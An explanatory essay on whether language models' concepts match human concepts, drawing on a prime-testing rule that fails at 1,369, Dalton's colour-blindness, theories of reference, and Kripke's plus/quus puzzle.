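# Alien concepts in language models, and whether they match human concepts beyond familiar cases

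## What is a concept in a language model, and what would make it alien?

A large language model is a computer program that learned from examples how to produce text, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These models now use most words much as people do. For example, they call 7 a prime number but not 9, and they call ripe tomatoes red. A model can agree with people on such cases and still have different concepts. A model's concept is *alien* if it differs from every human concept in how it works or which cases it covers, or if people have no corresponding concept. This possibility matters in practice because developers steer models with words such as "harm" and "honest", and the steering works only as far as the model's concepts match those of the people who wrote the instructions.

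Developers cannot simply install the right concepts in a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that people design how a model learns but do not specify what it learns.

### How a model learns

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. It takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how each token in the training text serves as the label for the tokens before it. When the model predicts poorly, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Training takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions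 of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which continues any text in the manner of its training data, including misinformation and abuse.

A second stage trains the model by reward. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes the scores are based on human preferences. People rank answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings and then scores the model's answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes this procedure step by step. For mathematics and computer code, a program can often check the answer directly.

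The training text contains definitions, and any current model can recite the definition of a prime number. Reciting it is a different skill from sorting numbers into primes and non-primes, though, and training rewards each skill only on the cases that come up. The *training distribution* is the range of those cases and how often each kind occurs. A new case is *out of distribution* only if it is unlike the cases in training. A model trained on sums of five-digit numbers will meet many five-digit sums it has never seen, and they are all in distribution. A sum of fifty-digit numbers is out of distribution, although the rule for adding is the same. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, also use longer numbers as out-of-distribution cases. They connect these cases to the philosopher Saul Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus", an invented operation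 that matches addition on every sum a person has done so far.

### What goes on inside, and how a probe reads it

While a model processes text, its units take on numerical values. A *representation* is a pattern in these values that the model uses to encode something. Not every pattern is a representation, and in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers draws two tests from theories of mental content. Under the first, which concerns information, a pattern represents cats if it reliably occurs when there are cats in the input. Under the second, which concerns use, the pattern should also affect what the system does next in ways related to cats.

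Researchers look for representations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. To find out whether a group of units encodes "cat", they record the units' activity on pictures with and without cats, then train the classifier to tell the two sets of recordings apart. If it does well, those units contain information about cats, but the network may not use it. In a 2023 experiment that Chalmers discusses, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and then trained probes to read off the state of each square. They then altered the activity so that a black square read as white, and the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the information than a successful probe alone, since correlations are easy to find in a large network.

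Probes rely on examples labelled by people, which limits what they can show about alien concepts. If two rules agree on every labelled example, a probe's success doesn't show which one the model follows.

### What a concept consists of

A concept is whatever lets a person or a model sort cases into those a word applies to and those it doesn't, and draw inferences from that sorting. We can therefore compare three things between people and models: how they sort cases, what inferences they draw, and what inside them makes both possible.

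The *extension* of a concept is the set of all cases it applies to, including cases nobody has met. The *reference* of a word, a related notion, is the thing or property it picks out in the world. A concept also has a role in inference. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" have the same extension, but the first leads directly to a conclusion about sides and the second to one about angles, and a pupil may know one concept without the other. The third aspect of a concept is its internal workings, the steps used to sort cases into those it applies to and those it doesn't.

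A model that matches people's concepts in one respect may not match them in another. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of property, such as sensory or social ones, that people and 21 language models attach to words. On abstract words, the human results correlated with each other at about 0.91, while even the strongest models correlated with them at only about 0.33. Larger models did not reliably do better. These figures concern what a word calls to mind, so they are evidence about its role in inference, but they don't show whether the models would apply it to the wrong things.

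### Three senses of "alien"

Writers on AI use "alien" loosely. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) find that writers apply it to superhuman ability, strange goals, and scientific ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they hear them. A system could have all of these and still think entirely in human concepts. When "alien" describes concepts themselves, it has three other uses with quite different implications.

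**Different workings, same extension.** A whole number greater than 1 is prime if nothing divides it except 1 and itself, and the schoolroom test is to try possible divisors in turn. There is a very different test, known as Wilson's theorem. Multiply together all the whole numbers below *n*, add 1, and see whether *n* divides the result. It does so exactly when *n* is prime. For 7 the calculation gives 721, which is 7 × 103. For 9 it gives 40,321, which leaves a remainder of 1. A model that ran this test would be doing something no schoolchild does, and it would be right about every number there is. Nobody who relied on its answers would come to harm through the strangeness of the method. (The same holds for a difference in role in inference, until some conclusion comes out false.)

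**Partial match.** Here the model's concept agrees with the human one on familiar cases and differs on others. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the human rule counts case *x* as falling under the word, and 0 if it does not. Let *m*(*x*) be the model's verdict on the same case, and let *D* be the training distribution. The match is partial when

*m*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for every case *x* in *D*, and

*m*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*) for at least one case *x* outside *D*.

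A model's concept has **no human counterpart** when the model draws a distinction for which people have no adequate concept, so there is no *h* to compare with *m*.

### A rule that works up to 1,368

Suppose a model learns to recognise primes from the numbers 32 to 1,368, and the rule it learns is "not divisible by any prime up to 31". Every non-prime in that range has a prime factor no bigger than its square root, which is below 37. The largest prime below 37 is 31, so the rule rejects every non-prime. (The range starts at 32 because the rule wrongly rejects 31, which is divisible by itself.) A teacher could test the model on all 1,337 numbers and find no mistake, but the rule would wrongly accept the next number, 1,369, which is 37 × 37.

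| Number | Factors | Prime? | Passes the model's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,361 | none | yes | yes |
| 1,363 | 29 × 47 | no | no |
| 1,367 | none | yes | yes |
| 1,369 | 37 × 37 | no | **yes** |
| 1,373 | none | yes | yes |
| 1,517 | 37 × 41 | no | **yes** |

Between 1,369 and 2,000, the rule is wrong about only nine numbers, which a spot check could easily miss. But about 15% of all whole numbers pass the rule, and that share stays the same as numbers get larger, while primes become rarer. Around one million, more than half of the numbers that pass are not prime. A common kind of encryption needs secret primes of about 300 digits. At that size, fewer than one in a hundred of the numbers that pass would be prime, so good test results on small numbers would not make the rule safe to use there.

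The danger lies in partial matches, which ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding. The usual check is to test a model on held-out examples from the training distribution, and a partial match, by definition, gets these right. Wilson's theorem is a much stranger test for primes than a short list of divisors, but it never fails. We can rely on it because it has been proved. There is usually no such proof for the workings of a trained network, so unfamiliar workings are a good reason to look for a mismatch.

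Number theorists already call the numbers that pass the faulty rule "37-rough." The rule is alien only as a concept of *prime*, because nobody uses that word to mean 37-rough.

Small networks do learn rules of this type. A number is squarefree if no square above 1 divides it, so 10 is squarefree and 12, which is divisible by 4, is not. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, describes how a standard network slowly learns to detect divisibility by 4, 9, 25 and so on, and can be right about 96.7% of the time by calling everything else squarefree. In the main experiments, Lowry-Duda disguised the numbers so that such divisibility was hard to detect. The networks were still right 70.6% of the time, compared with 60.8% for always answering "squarefree", because about 81% of odd numbers are squarefree but only 41% of even numbers are. The networks had learned something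 about small primes, not how to tell whether a number is squarefree.

François Charton found a similar result with greatest common divisors. In *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023), a small network got 84.7% of pairs right, but it could produce only products of 2 and 5, the primes that divide 10, because divisibility by these shows in a number's last digits. It would therefore give 1 as the greatest common divisor of 9 and 21, when the correct answer is 3.

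These networks are much smaller than a language model, and they fit the definition only approximately, because some of their errors fall on familiar cases too. For example, the rule that checks only for divisibility by 4, 9 and 25 wrongly counts 49 as squarefree. The definition also idealises by assuming that people share one rule *h*, which is true of "prime" but not of "harm", and that the model has a stable rule *m*.

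That last assumption can fail, judging from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which has the closest published definition to this one. The paper starts from the idea that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in few and predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a short set of questions can be enough to show that a person has understood. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers that whole set correctly and still has the wrong concept. Seven models defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example. The models, which include GPT-4o, date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are no guide to present systems. The models were also inconsistent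 with themselves, and an inconsistent model may not have a definite rule, even a wrong one.

### Concepts only the machine has

In a 2023 talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim drew two overlapping circles, M for the concepts machines have and H for the concepts humans have. Kim introduced the picture with an example involving two people. The Korean word *jeong* names an affection that is never romantic and only grows with time, and explaining it properly to an outsider requires explaining a good deal of Korean culture. The gap between people and machines may be wider. Kim places move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in the part of M outside H. Players can partly explain the move in hindsight, but they cannot turn it into a general lesson.

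No one knows how much lies in that region. Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that there is room for a great deal. Any distinction a model might draw divides its possible internal states into two groups. If there are infinitely many states, there are too many possible divisions to fit even in an infinite list. The finite descriptions in any language do fit in such a list, so most divisions have no description. A real network has a finite number *N* of states and therefore 2^*N* divisions, all of which can be described, but most of the descriptions would be hopelessly long. Pierucci and colleagues recognise that this is a weak result, because nearly all of those divisions are noise, and whether trained models use any that people cannot grasp is an empirical question. They also rightly warn that researchers have mostly found familiar concepts in models while searching mostly with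 probes and other tools built around such concepts.

The undated essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* speculates that advanced systems will probably keep something like the human concept of a dog, since there may be no better way to pick out dogs. It suggests that alien concepts are more likely in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts with more useful ones.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even the concepts people and machines seem to share would prove to differ on careful inspection. This is one of their reasons for wanting to coin new words for machine concepts. Their example is a single unit in a 2017 OpenAI network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. People named it the "sentiment neuron", and Hewitt and colleagues think the name encourages readers to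 assume too much. They do not test their expectation or say what sort of difference an inspection would find. The label would be harmless if the unit sorted every text as readers do, even if it relied on patterns that no reader notices. But if the unit sorted only familiar kinds of text that way, the label would mislead people when they used the unit on other kinds.

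## Can a colour-blind person mean what others mean by "red"?

People with red-green colour-blindness usually call tomatoes red and grass green, like everyone else, although they sort some coloured things differently. Some go for years without noticing that they are colour-blind. They resemble a language model whose words match ours on familiar cases. Colour-blindness is easier to study, because physiologists know what causes it and colour-blind people can describe what they see.

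The eye detects colour by comparing signals from three types of cone, the retinal cells we use in daylight, which respond most strongly to long, middle and short wavelengths of light. Red things and green things differ mainly in how strongly they stimulate the long-wave cones compared with the middle-wave ones. Some people lack one of these two types, and others have a version with altered sensitivity, so the comparison gives them little or no information. In *John Dalton's eyes*, a history of colour vision, Franklin says that nearly 8% of men in Europe and North America have one of these conditions. People with altered cones are less likely to realise they are colour-blind than people who lack a type.

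Colour-blind people name most colours correctly by using other cues. Two colours may differ in brightness, a driver can tell which traffic light is lit by its position, and everyone learns that ripe strawberries are red. Such cues work as long as they match the colour. The Ishihara test removes them by hiding a number among dots of various sizes, so that only colour distinguishes the number from the background. On one plate, most people read 74 and a colour-blind person may read 21.

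### Dalton's geranium

The English chemist John Dalton did not learn that his vision was unusual until his mid-twenties. He described the discovery in *Extraordinary Facts relating to the Vision of Colours*, a paper he read to a Manchester society in October 1794. It opens with the remark that people can talk intelligibly about colours even if the same object gives them different ideas (Menéndez's Spanish edition, *Hechos extraordinarios relacionados con la visión de los colores*, 2018). This requires only that each object affects each person the same way every time, and that things that look different to one person also look different to the others. Dalton's point was that the second condition can fail without anyone noticing.

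By then he knew the theory of light well. Around 1790 he took up botany, which forced him to pay attention to the colours of flowers. He had no trouble with white, yellow and green, but blue, purple, pink and crimson all seemed to him to be kinds of blue. When he asked people whether a flower was blue or pink, they generally thought he was joking. He decided that "several colours were injudiciously named" (in the English text that Franklin quotes). He had also learned some names by rote, so he called blood red even though it looked to him much like the colour other people call bottle green.

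In the autumn of 1792, John Dalton happened to look at a pink geranium by candlelight. It had looked sky-blue to him by day, but now it looked red, with no blue in it. He assumed that everyone would see the change. His friends told him that the flower looked much the same in either light, and only his brother saw the same change.

This happens because pink petals reflect light from both ends of the spectrum, and a candle gives off very little short-wave light. For Dalton, the blue part dominated by day and almost vanished by candlelight. He checked this by letting the candle shine through a transparent blue liquid, which made pink things look light blue to him again. Most people can also compare the long-wave and middle-wave signals, so they see the petals as pink in both lights.

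Dalton and his friends already disagreed about the colours of ordinary flowers in daylight, so his concept of pink was not strictly a partial match for theirs. He blamed the words and his friends suspected a joke, so none of them treated the disagreement as evidence about his eyes. With the geranium, they could compare answers to a question that needed no colour names: whether the flower looked the same as before. Their answers differed, and bad naming could not explain why. People who study language models can make Dalton's earlier mistake too, by blaming an odd answer on a badly worded question.

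He went on to find about twenty people with vision like his. Of 25 pupils to whom he once explained the subject, two had the same kind of vision without knowing it. They too had found the names of certain colours confusing. Dalton missed distinctions that others made, but some drab colours that other people called nearly identical looked very different to him.

Dalton wrongly believed that his colour blindness came from a blue-tinted fluid in his eyes, and he asked his doctor to check after his death. The doctor did so in 1844 and found the fluid clear. In 1995, British scientists analysed DNA from the preserved remains of his eyes and found that he had lacked the gene for the middle-wave cones. Dalton had discovered that he sorted colours differently from other people, and roughly which colours, without correctly understanding the cause.

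### What words can teach about colour

Colour-blind people can learn from how others talk that red and green are supposed to look very different, even if the two look alike to them. In 1992, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper compared people's judgments of how similar colours are when they saw the colours and when they were given only the names. When they saw the colours, people with red-green colour-blindness judged reds and greens to be much more alike than other people did. When they were given only the names, their judgments were close to everyone else's. A test that used only words would therefore have missed their colour-blindness, and most tests of language models are carried out in words.

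People born blind have never experienced colour, and nothing in touch or hearing corresponds to it. Yet they largely agree with sighted people about which colours are similar, and they expect two strawberries to match in colour more often than two cars do. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier work that found this. Some of what blind people know about colour is facts they could have been told, such as that school buses are yellow. To test whether they could also work out things nobody had told them, Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours man-made objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual.

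The blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a reference group of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for the other sighted participants' estimates. They seem to have reasoned from what each object is for. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children, and that colours catch a child's attention.

The experiment also included a text-only version of GPT-4. Its estimates correlated with each human group's at about 0.5. For the difference in colourfulness within each pair, its estimates correlated fairly well with the blind participants' (0.6) but not reliably with the sighted participants' (0.23). Its explanation of its number for the instruction manual referred to manuals it had "seen". Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model had anything like the blind participants' understanding of purposes, or reached similar numbers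 because it was trained on so much text.

On another measure, GPT-4 came closer to people with ordinary colour vision than colour-blind people did. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) compared similarity ratings for 93 colours from 426 people with ordinary colour vision, 257 people with red-green colour-blindness, and GPT-4, which received the colours as written codes. The study matched colours between groups using only the pattern of similarities, much as one might match two unlabelled maps by the distances between towns. This method correctly matched 91.4% of colours between GPT-4 and the people with ordinary colour vision, but only 7.53% between the colour-blind group and those same people, where chance would give about 1%.

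The measure is strict, and the two groups of people agreed more than the low figure suggests, since their ratings still correlated at 0.57. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because each colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light, which is the information a colour-blind eye loses. But similarities calculated directly from those three amounts matched the ordinary viewers on only 5.38% of colours, so GPT-4 had also learned something about how people judge colours.

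It is less clear that GPT-4 learned this from words. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they used as trained only on text, but Kawakita and colleagues included GPT-4 partly to explore the effect of visual input. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 11.8%. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that earlier models trained on text alone captured some of the structure of colour. According to a review of brain studies discussed in *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, blind and sighted people share a form of colour knowledge that comes from language, and sighted people have a second form that comes from the senses.

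### What colour is "math"?

In *Statistical or Embodied?* (*Cognitive Science*, 2025), Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues compared how colour-seeing adults, colour-blind adults, painters and GPT-3.5 answered questions about colour that have no standard answer in text. The main survey included more than 500 men with ordinary colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men, according to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025). Participants chose which of a dozen colours best and least matched words such as "shame", "sociology", "three" and the invented "gricker". The researchers put each question to GPT-3.5 more than 100 times.

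Typically, between 20% and 40% of the men chose the same colour for a given word, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Colour-blind and colour-seeing men agreed with each other more than either group agreed with GPT-3.5. People and the model both matched "math" with blue most often. But for "gricker" people chose grey while the model overwhelmingly chose green, and for the opposite of "math" people most often chose pink while the model most often chose purple.

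The researchers also asked for explanations of colour metaphors. *Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?* (McNulty, 2025) reports that painters were best at explaining unfamiliar ones. GPT-3.5 could explain "it was a very pink party" by linking pink with happiness and love, but it failed more often than people did on phrases such as "the meeting made him burgundy".

The team drew two different conclusions from the agreement between colour-blind and colour-seeing people. *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, a summary for the Cognitive Science Society, says the agreement suggests that seeing colour is not strictly necessary for understanding colour language. In AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argued that colour-blind people would have resembled the model more closely if they had relied on word statistics alone. They have emotions and hear sounds as other people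 do. Most also see a good deal of colour, so the data fit both readings. People born blind would have been a better test, but they were not one of the four groups.

The choices are weak evidence of a mistaken concept, since "gricker" has no correct colour. "Grey" and "green" both start with the same two letters as "gricker", so either answer could come from spelling rather than eyesight. Like the findings of *The Grounding Gap*, the results concern word associations, not which things the model would apply the words to. They may also apply only to an old model. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, tested GPT-4 on 71 colours and found that its ratings of how well the colours fit various concepts correlated strongly with people's.

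### Sharing a reference without sharing an experience

These experiments don't settle whether a colour-blind speaker *means* the same by "red" as other people do. That depends on what determines what a word refers to. On a view long popular in philosophy, the speaker's own beliefs and experiences determine this, so Dalton's "red" would refer to something different from his friends' "red". In the 1970s Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued instead that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, a position called externalism.

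What a word means can depend partly on its history. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to different substances on the two planets, because the people on each had used it for the liquid around them.

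Reference can also depend on deference, where a speaker lets others settle what a word applies to. Putnam's example was someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech. If that person calls an elm a beech, the statement is false, so their word "beech" must still refer to beeches. Burge described a patient who tells a doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge concluded that the patient had held a false belief about arthritis, rather than a true belief about a category of his own.

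Burge's patient resembles a model with a partial match. He applies "arthritis" correctly in familiar cases and wrongly in a new one, but he still refers to arthritis. Dalton can refer to pink in the same way. When he asked other people whether a flower was blue or pink, he treated them as authorities on where those words apply, even though he complained about the words.

A colour-blind person can mean what others mean by "red" in the sense that they refer to the same colour, even if they use a different rule to sort things into red and not red. Shared reference makes a wrong verdict a mistake rather than a correct statement in another language, but it doesn't prevent the mistake. If a model's word "prime" refers to the primes but its rule counts 1,369 as prime, the model's answer is false, and anyone who relies on it is no better off than if the word had meant something else.

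### Do a model's words refer?

The usual argument that a language model's words don't refer to anything is that the model receives only strings of symbols, and has never tasted an apple or sorted one from an orange. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that people don't need such contact to refer to things. They imagine Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from one false sentence, which credits Peano with a proof that was really Gödel's. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so he is referring to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't be referring to anyone. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, and a model's training text comes from that community too.

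Mandelkern and Linzen's central question is whether the model itself belongs to the community, and they leave it open. They think the model looks closer to Luke than to the ants, since it uses language in ordinary ways. They also ask the reader to imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to exchange messages through a screen. They expect most people to accept that Izzy can write about Peano. The example is less helpful than it appears, because Izzy is a human with human intentions, and whether models have intentions is one of the points in dispute.

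*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism, but holds that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to use the word as others do. A person can have that intention without knowing anything about what the word refers to, so Luke's ignorance doesn't show that intentions are unnecessary. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be needed, but say it would have to be very undemanding, because small children refer successfully without any clear idea of a speech community.

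*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reviews work by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who propose a different test that doesn't require intentions. A system's internal states must carry information about things in the world, and those states must have been selected, over the system's history, because they carry it. These conditions resemble the two tests for representation that Chalmers discusses, except that the second condition concerns where a state came from instead of what it does now. Researchers could in principle check the conditions one concept at a time, and a model might meet them for "seven" but not for "crimson".

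### Could non-human rules fix what a model means?

Both sides of that dispute assume that if a model's words mean anything, they get their meaning in roughly the way ours do. Cappelen and Dever (2024) question this in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. They argue that what makes words mean what they do, the subject of metasemantics, depends on the users of a language. Our names refer by way of their history because we care about that history when we use them, and our other words depend on experts because we let experts correct us. Users who behaved differently could have a language whose words get their meaning differently.

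For example, they suggest that what the early language model GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, the archive of web pages that supplied most of its training text, extracts and stores text. They recognise that such proposals are easy to make, since someone could equally claim that a pet rock says it is snowing because of where its quartz crystals lie. A serious proposal has to explain how the suggested rule could give words content that is useful for something, such as explaining or assessing what the system does. They offer no such explanation for Common Crawl, so there is little reason yet to believe that example. They also note that a non-human rule could still produce familiar meanings.

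Cappelen and Dever also consider the reverse case, in which people defer to a machine. Suppose a system searching medical and economic records flashes a red light when it detects a cause of falling lifespans that fits no human category. People could define a new word, "gloobish", as whatever makes the light flash, but they would understand the cause no better than before. To make "gloobish" mean the cause itself, they would have to borrow the machine's meaning as Luke borrows Peano's name, and Cappelen and Dever doubt that people can defer to machines in this way. They present their chapter on alien content as speculation, though, and in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) they defend the view that ChatGPT is a full user of language.

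*AI and Alien Languages* distinguishes three possibilities that Cappelen and Dever treat as one. A language might have words for categories that seem gerrymandered to us. Its sentences might be built from parts that are nothing like our names and predicates. Or it might have no sentences that are true or false. Eklund reserves "alien" for the last two, because a strange category is still a category. So a partial match, in which a familiar word stands for an odd category, would not count as alien for Eklund.

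Eklund also warns against judging how alien a language is by how its sentences look. A sentence like "mortal senile wise" expresses an ordinary thought in unusual grammar if it just means that something is mortal, senile and wise. Conversely, a language model's sentences might look ordinary but have an alien structure, because the model processes language so differently from people. Eklund calls this speculation and grants that the most reasonable view may be that the model's sentences mean the same as ours. An alien structure seems more likely in a language that AI systems develop by themselves.

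### Where the comparison fails

Dalton was able to discover that his colour vision was unusual. He questioned his friends, sent coloured ribbons to a family with similar vision, and afterwards knew which of his own colour judgments to distrust. A language model can accept a correction during a conversation, but this does not change its weights. Unless developers store the correction or retrain the model, it will use the same concept as before with the next user.

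For a related reason, it is doubtful that language models defer to experts as Burge's patient does. The patient accepts the doctor's correction because the doctor knows what "arthritis" means, and he would presumably not believe a stranger who told him that arthritis was a disease of the hair. A model that yields to any firm objection, right or wrong, is not deferring in this sense.

Colour-blind people also share the rest of human psychology with everyone else, so nobody expects them to have an unusual concept of promises or pain. Their eyes differ in one known respect, which lets scientists predict the colours they will confuse. If a language model's concepts don't match human ones, nobody can say in advance which unfamiliar cases would reveal the mismatch, or whether it affects one word or many.

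Finally, Dalton lived among people who mostly saw colours differently from him and could tell him so. If he had asked only his brother, who saw the geranium as he did, he would have concluded that the flower changed colour for everyone. Developers who check one model's judgments against those of another with similar training take the same risk.

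## Why does agreement on past cases leave the concept open?

Dalton and his friends disagreed about a case that none of them had thought to consider, a pink flower seen by candlelight. More testing can't rule out such surprises, because any set of tests is finite and most concepts cover an unlimited number of cases. As several twentieth-century philosophers argued, a finite record of use always fits more than one concept. How much this matters for a language model depends on which of those concepts its training is likely to produce.

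### 68 plus 57

Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as a problem he had found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work, without endorsing it. Imagine someone who has done many sums but has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, because a lifetime has room for only so many sums.) This person works out 68 plus 57 and gets 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because the person has always used "plus" to mean a different operation, "quus":

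*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

The person cannot refute this by pointing to past answers, because every sum they have done fits both quus and addition. For example, 2 quus 2 is 4 and 55 quus 55 is 110.

Appealing to a more basic rule, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result, does not help either. The sceptic can reply that by "count" the person meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule in the same way.

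Kripke called the sceptic's suggestion wild, but not logically impossible. The sceptic even grants the person a perfect memory and full knowledge of their own mind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. The sceptic asks what fact about the person made "plus" mean addition, and concludes that there was none.

That conclusion would apply to people as much as to machines, and philosophers still dispute it. The argument that a model's concept might match ours only partially needs just a weaker conclusion, that past answers don't show which rule produced them. If a model has got all sums of numbers below 57 right, its developer can find out how it adds 68 and 57 by asking it. Until then, the model's record is equally consistent with an answer of 125 and an answer of 5.

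The same problem arises outside arithmetic. Kripke also defined a "tabair" as a table anywhere except at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair at its base. Someone who has never been to the Eiffel Tower may have used "table" only in ways that also fit "tabair".

### Grue and gavagai

Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about prediction in the 1950s. An object is "grue" if it is green before some chosen time and blue afterwards. If the time is the end of 2030, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different expectations about emeralds in 2031.

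Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date, green afterwards) would need a date to define "green". So which of two rules is simpler depends on the learner's starting vocabulary. For François Charton's network, that vocabulary was decimal digits, which favoured rules about 2 and 5.

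In W. V. Quine's 1960 example, a linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". One new sum is enough to tell "plus" from "quus", but these three translations agree about when to say "gavagai" on every occasion, past or future, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage of a rabbit's life. Asking how many gavagai there are would help only if the linguist already knew how to say "how many" and "the same one" in that language, and Quine argued that different translations of those phrases could make any of the three meanings fit.

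No unfamiliar scene would reveal a mismatch like this, so it is not a partial match. It is harmless to anyone who only wants the right verdicts, just as an unusual test for primes is harmless if it is correct.

### From speakers to language models

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to language models, with the training distribution in place of the person's past sums. They argue that if a model passes a test on numbers longer than any in its training, the test has only added more past cases, and the sceptic can choose a quus that differs from addition only on still longer numbers. They therefore don't accept good scores on unfamiliar cases as sufficient evidence that a model has learned a rule.

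One is that a trained model has dispositions as well as a record of past answers. It assigns probabilities to the next token even in contexts that nobody has given it yet, so it is already disposed to answer 68 plus 57 in one way or another. Barman and colleagues ask how anyone would know that this is a disposition to add rather than to "quadd". A developer can check the model's answer to any one sum by running it, but nobody can run it on every sum.

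The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other objections Kripke raised to dispositions. One is that some numbers are too long for any person to take in, so people have no disposition to add them. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there, and that people might have dispositions about huge numbers in the same sense. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, while a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. A language model can also take in only a limited amount of text. Its dispositions therefore fit both addition and an operation that differs from addition only on numbers too long for the model to read, although that difference could never cause a wrong answer.

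The other objection concerns mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 plus 19. If dispositions determine meaning, Smith's "plus" means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. But most people would say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. Similarly, a model that calls 1,369 prime may have the wrong concept, or it may have the right one and apply it badly. A partial match is defined by comparing verdicts, so both cases count as partial matches if the error is systematic.

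Another reply is that developers can give the model an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data equally well. Barman and colleagues respond that although a transformer, the type of network used in language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure, this doesn't show that it can learn new rules from examples. This is their weakest answer, because a bias that helps with one important rule is worth having even if it doesn't help with every rule. In their addition experiments, they credit such a bias with most of the improvement on longer numbers.

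Barman and colleagues also consider *learning in the limit*, a theory about learners who see more and more cases and can revise their answers. Such a learner succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer. For instance, to learn whether every number in an endless sequence is positive, it can answer "yes" until it sees one that isn't, so it changes its answer at most once. They object that this assumes "positive" keeps the same meaning as the sequence grows, which is what Kripke's sceptic questions.

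The learner also can't tell whether it will need to revise its guess again. Suppose its rule counts a number as prime if no prime up to 31 divides it. After failing at 1,369, the learner could add 37 to its list of divisors. It would then be right until 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If it added 41, it would fail again at 1,849, which is 43 × 43. With this kind of guess, the learner could go on correcting itself forever without reaching the concept of a prime.

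Kripke answered, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that a community's shared practice makes 125 correct. We say that people mean addition if their answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct them when they go wrong. Barman and colleagues point out that other people correct a speaker all the time, while a model is tested against a fixed list of cases and judgments. This difference shrinks when developers retrain a model on errors that users report. But retraining helps only where someone notices the error, and in some new cases people may have no settled answer.

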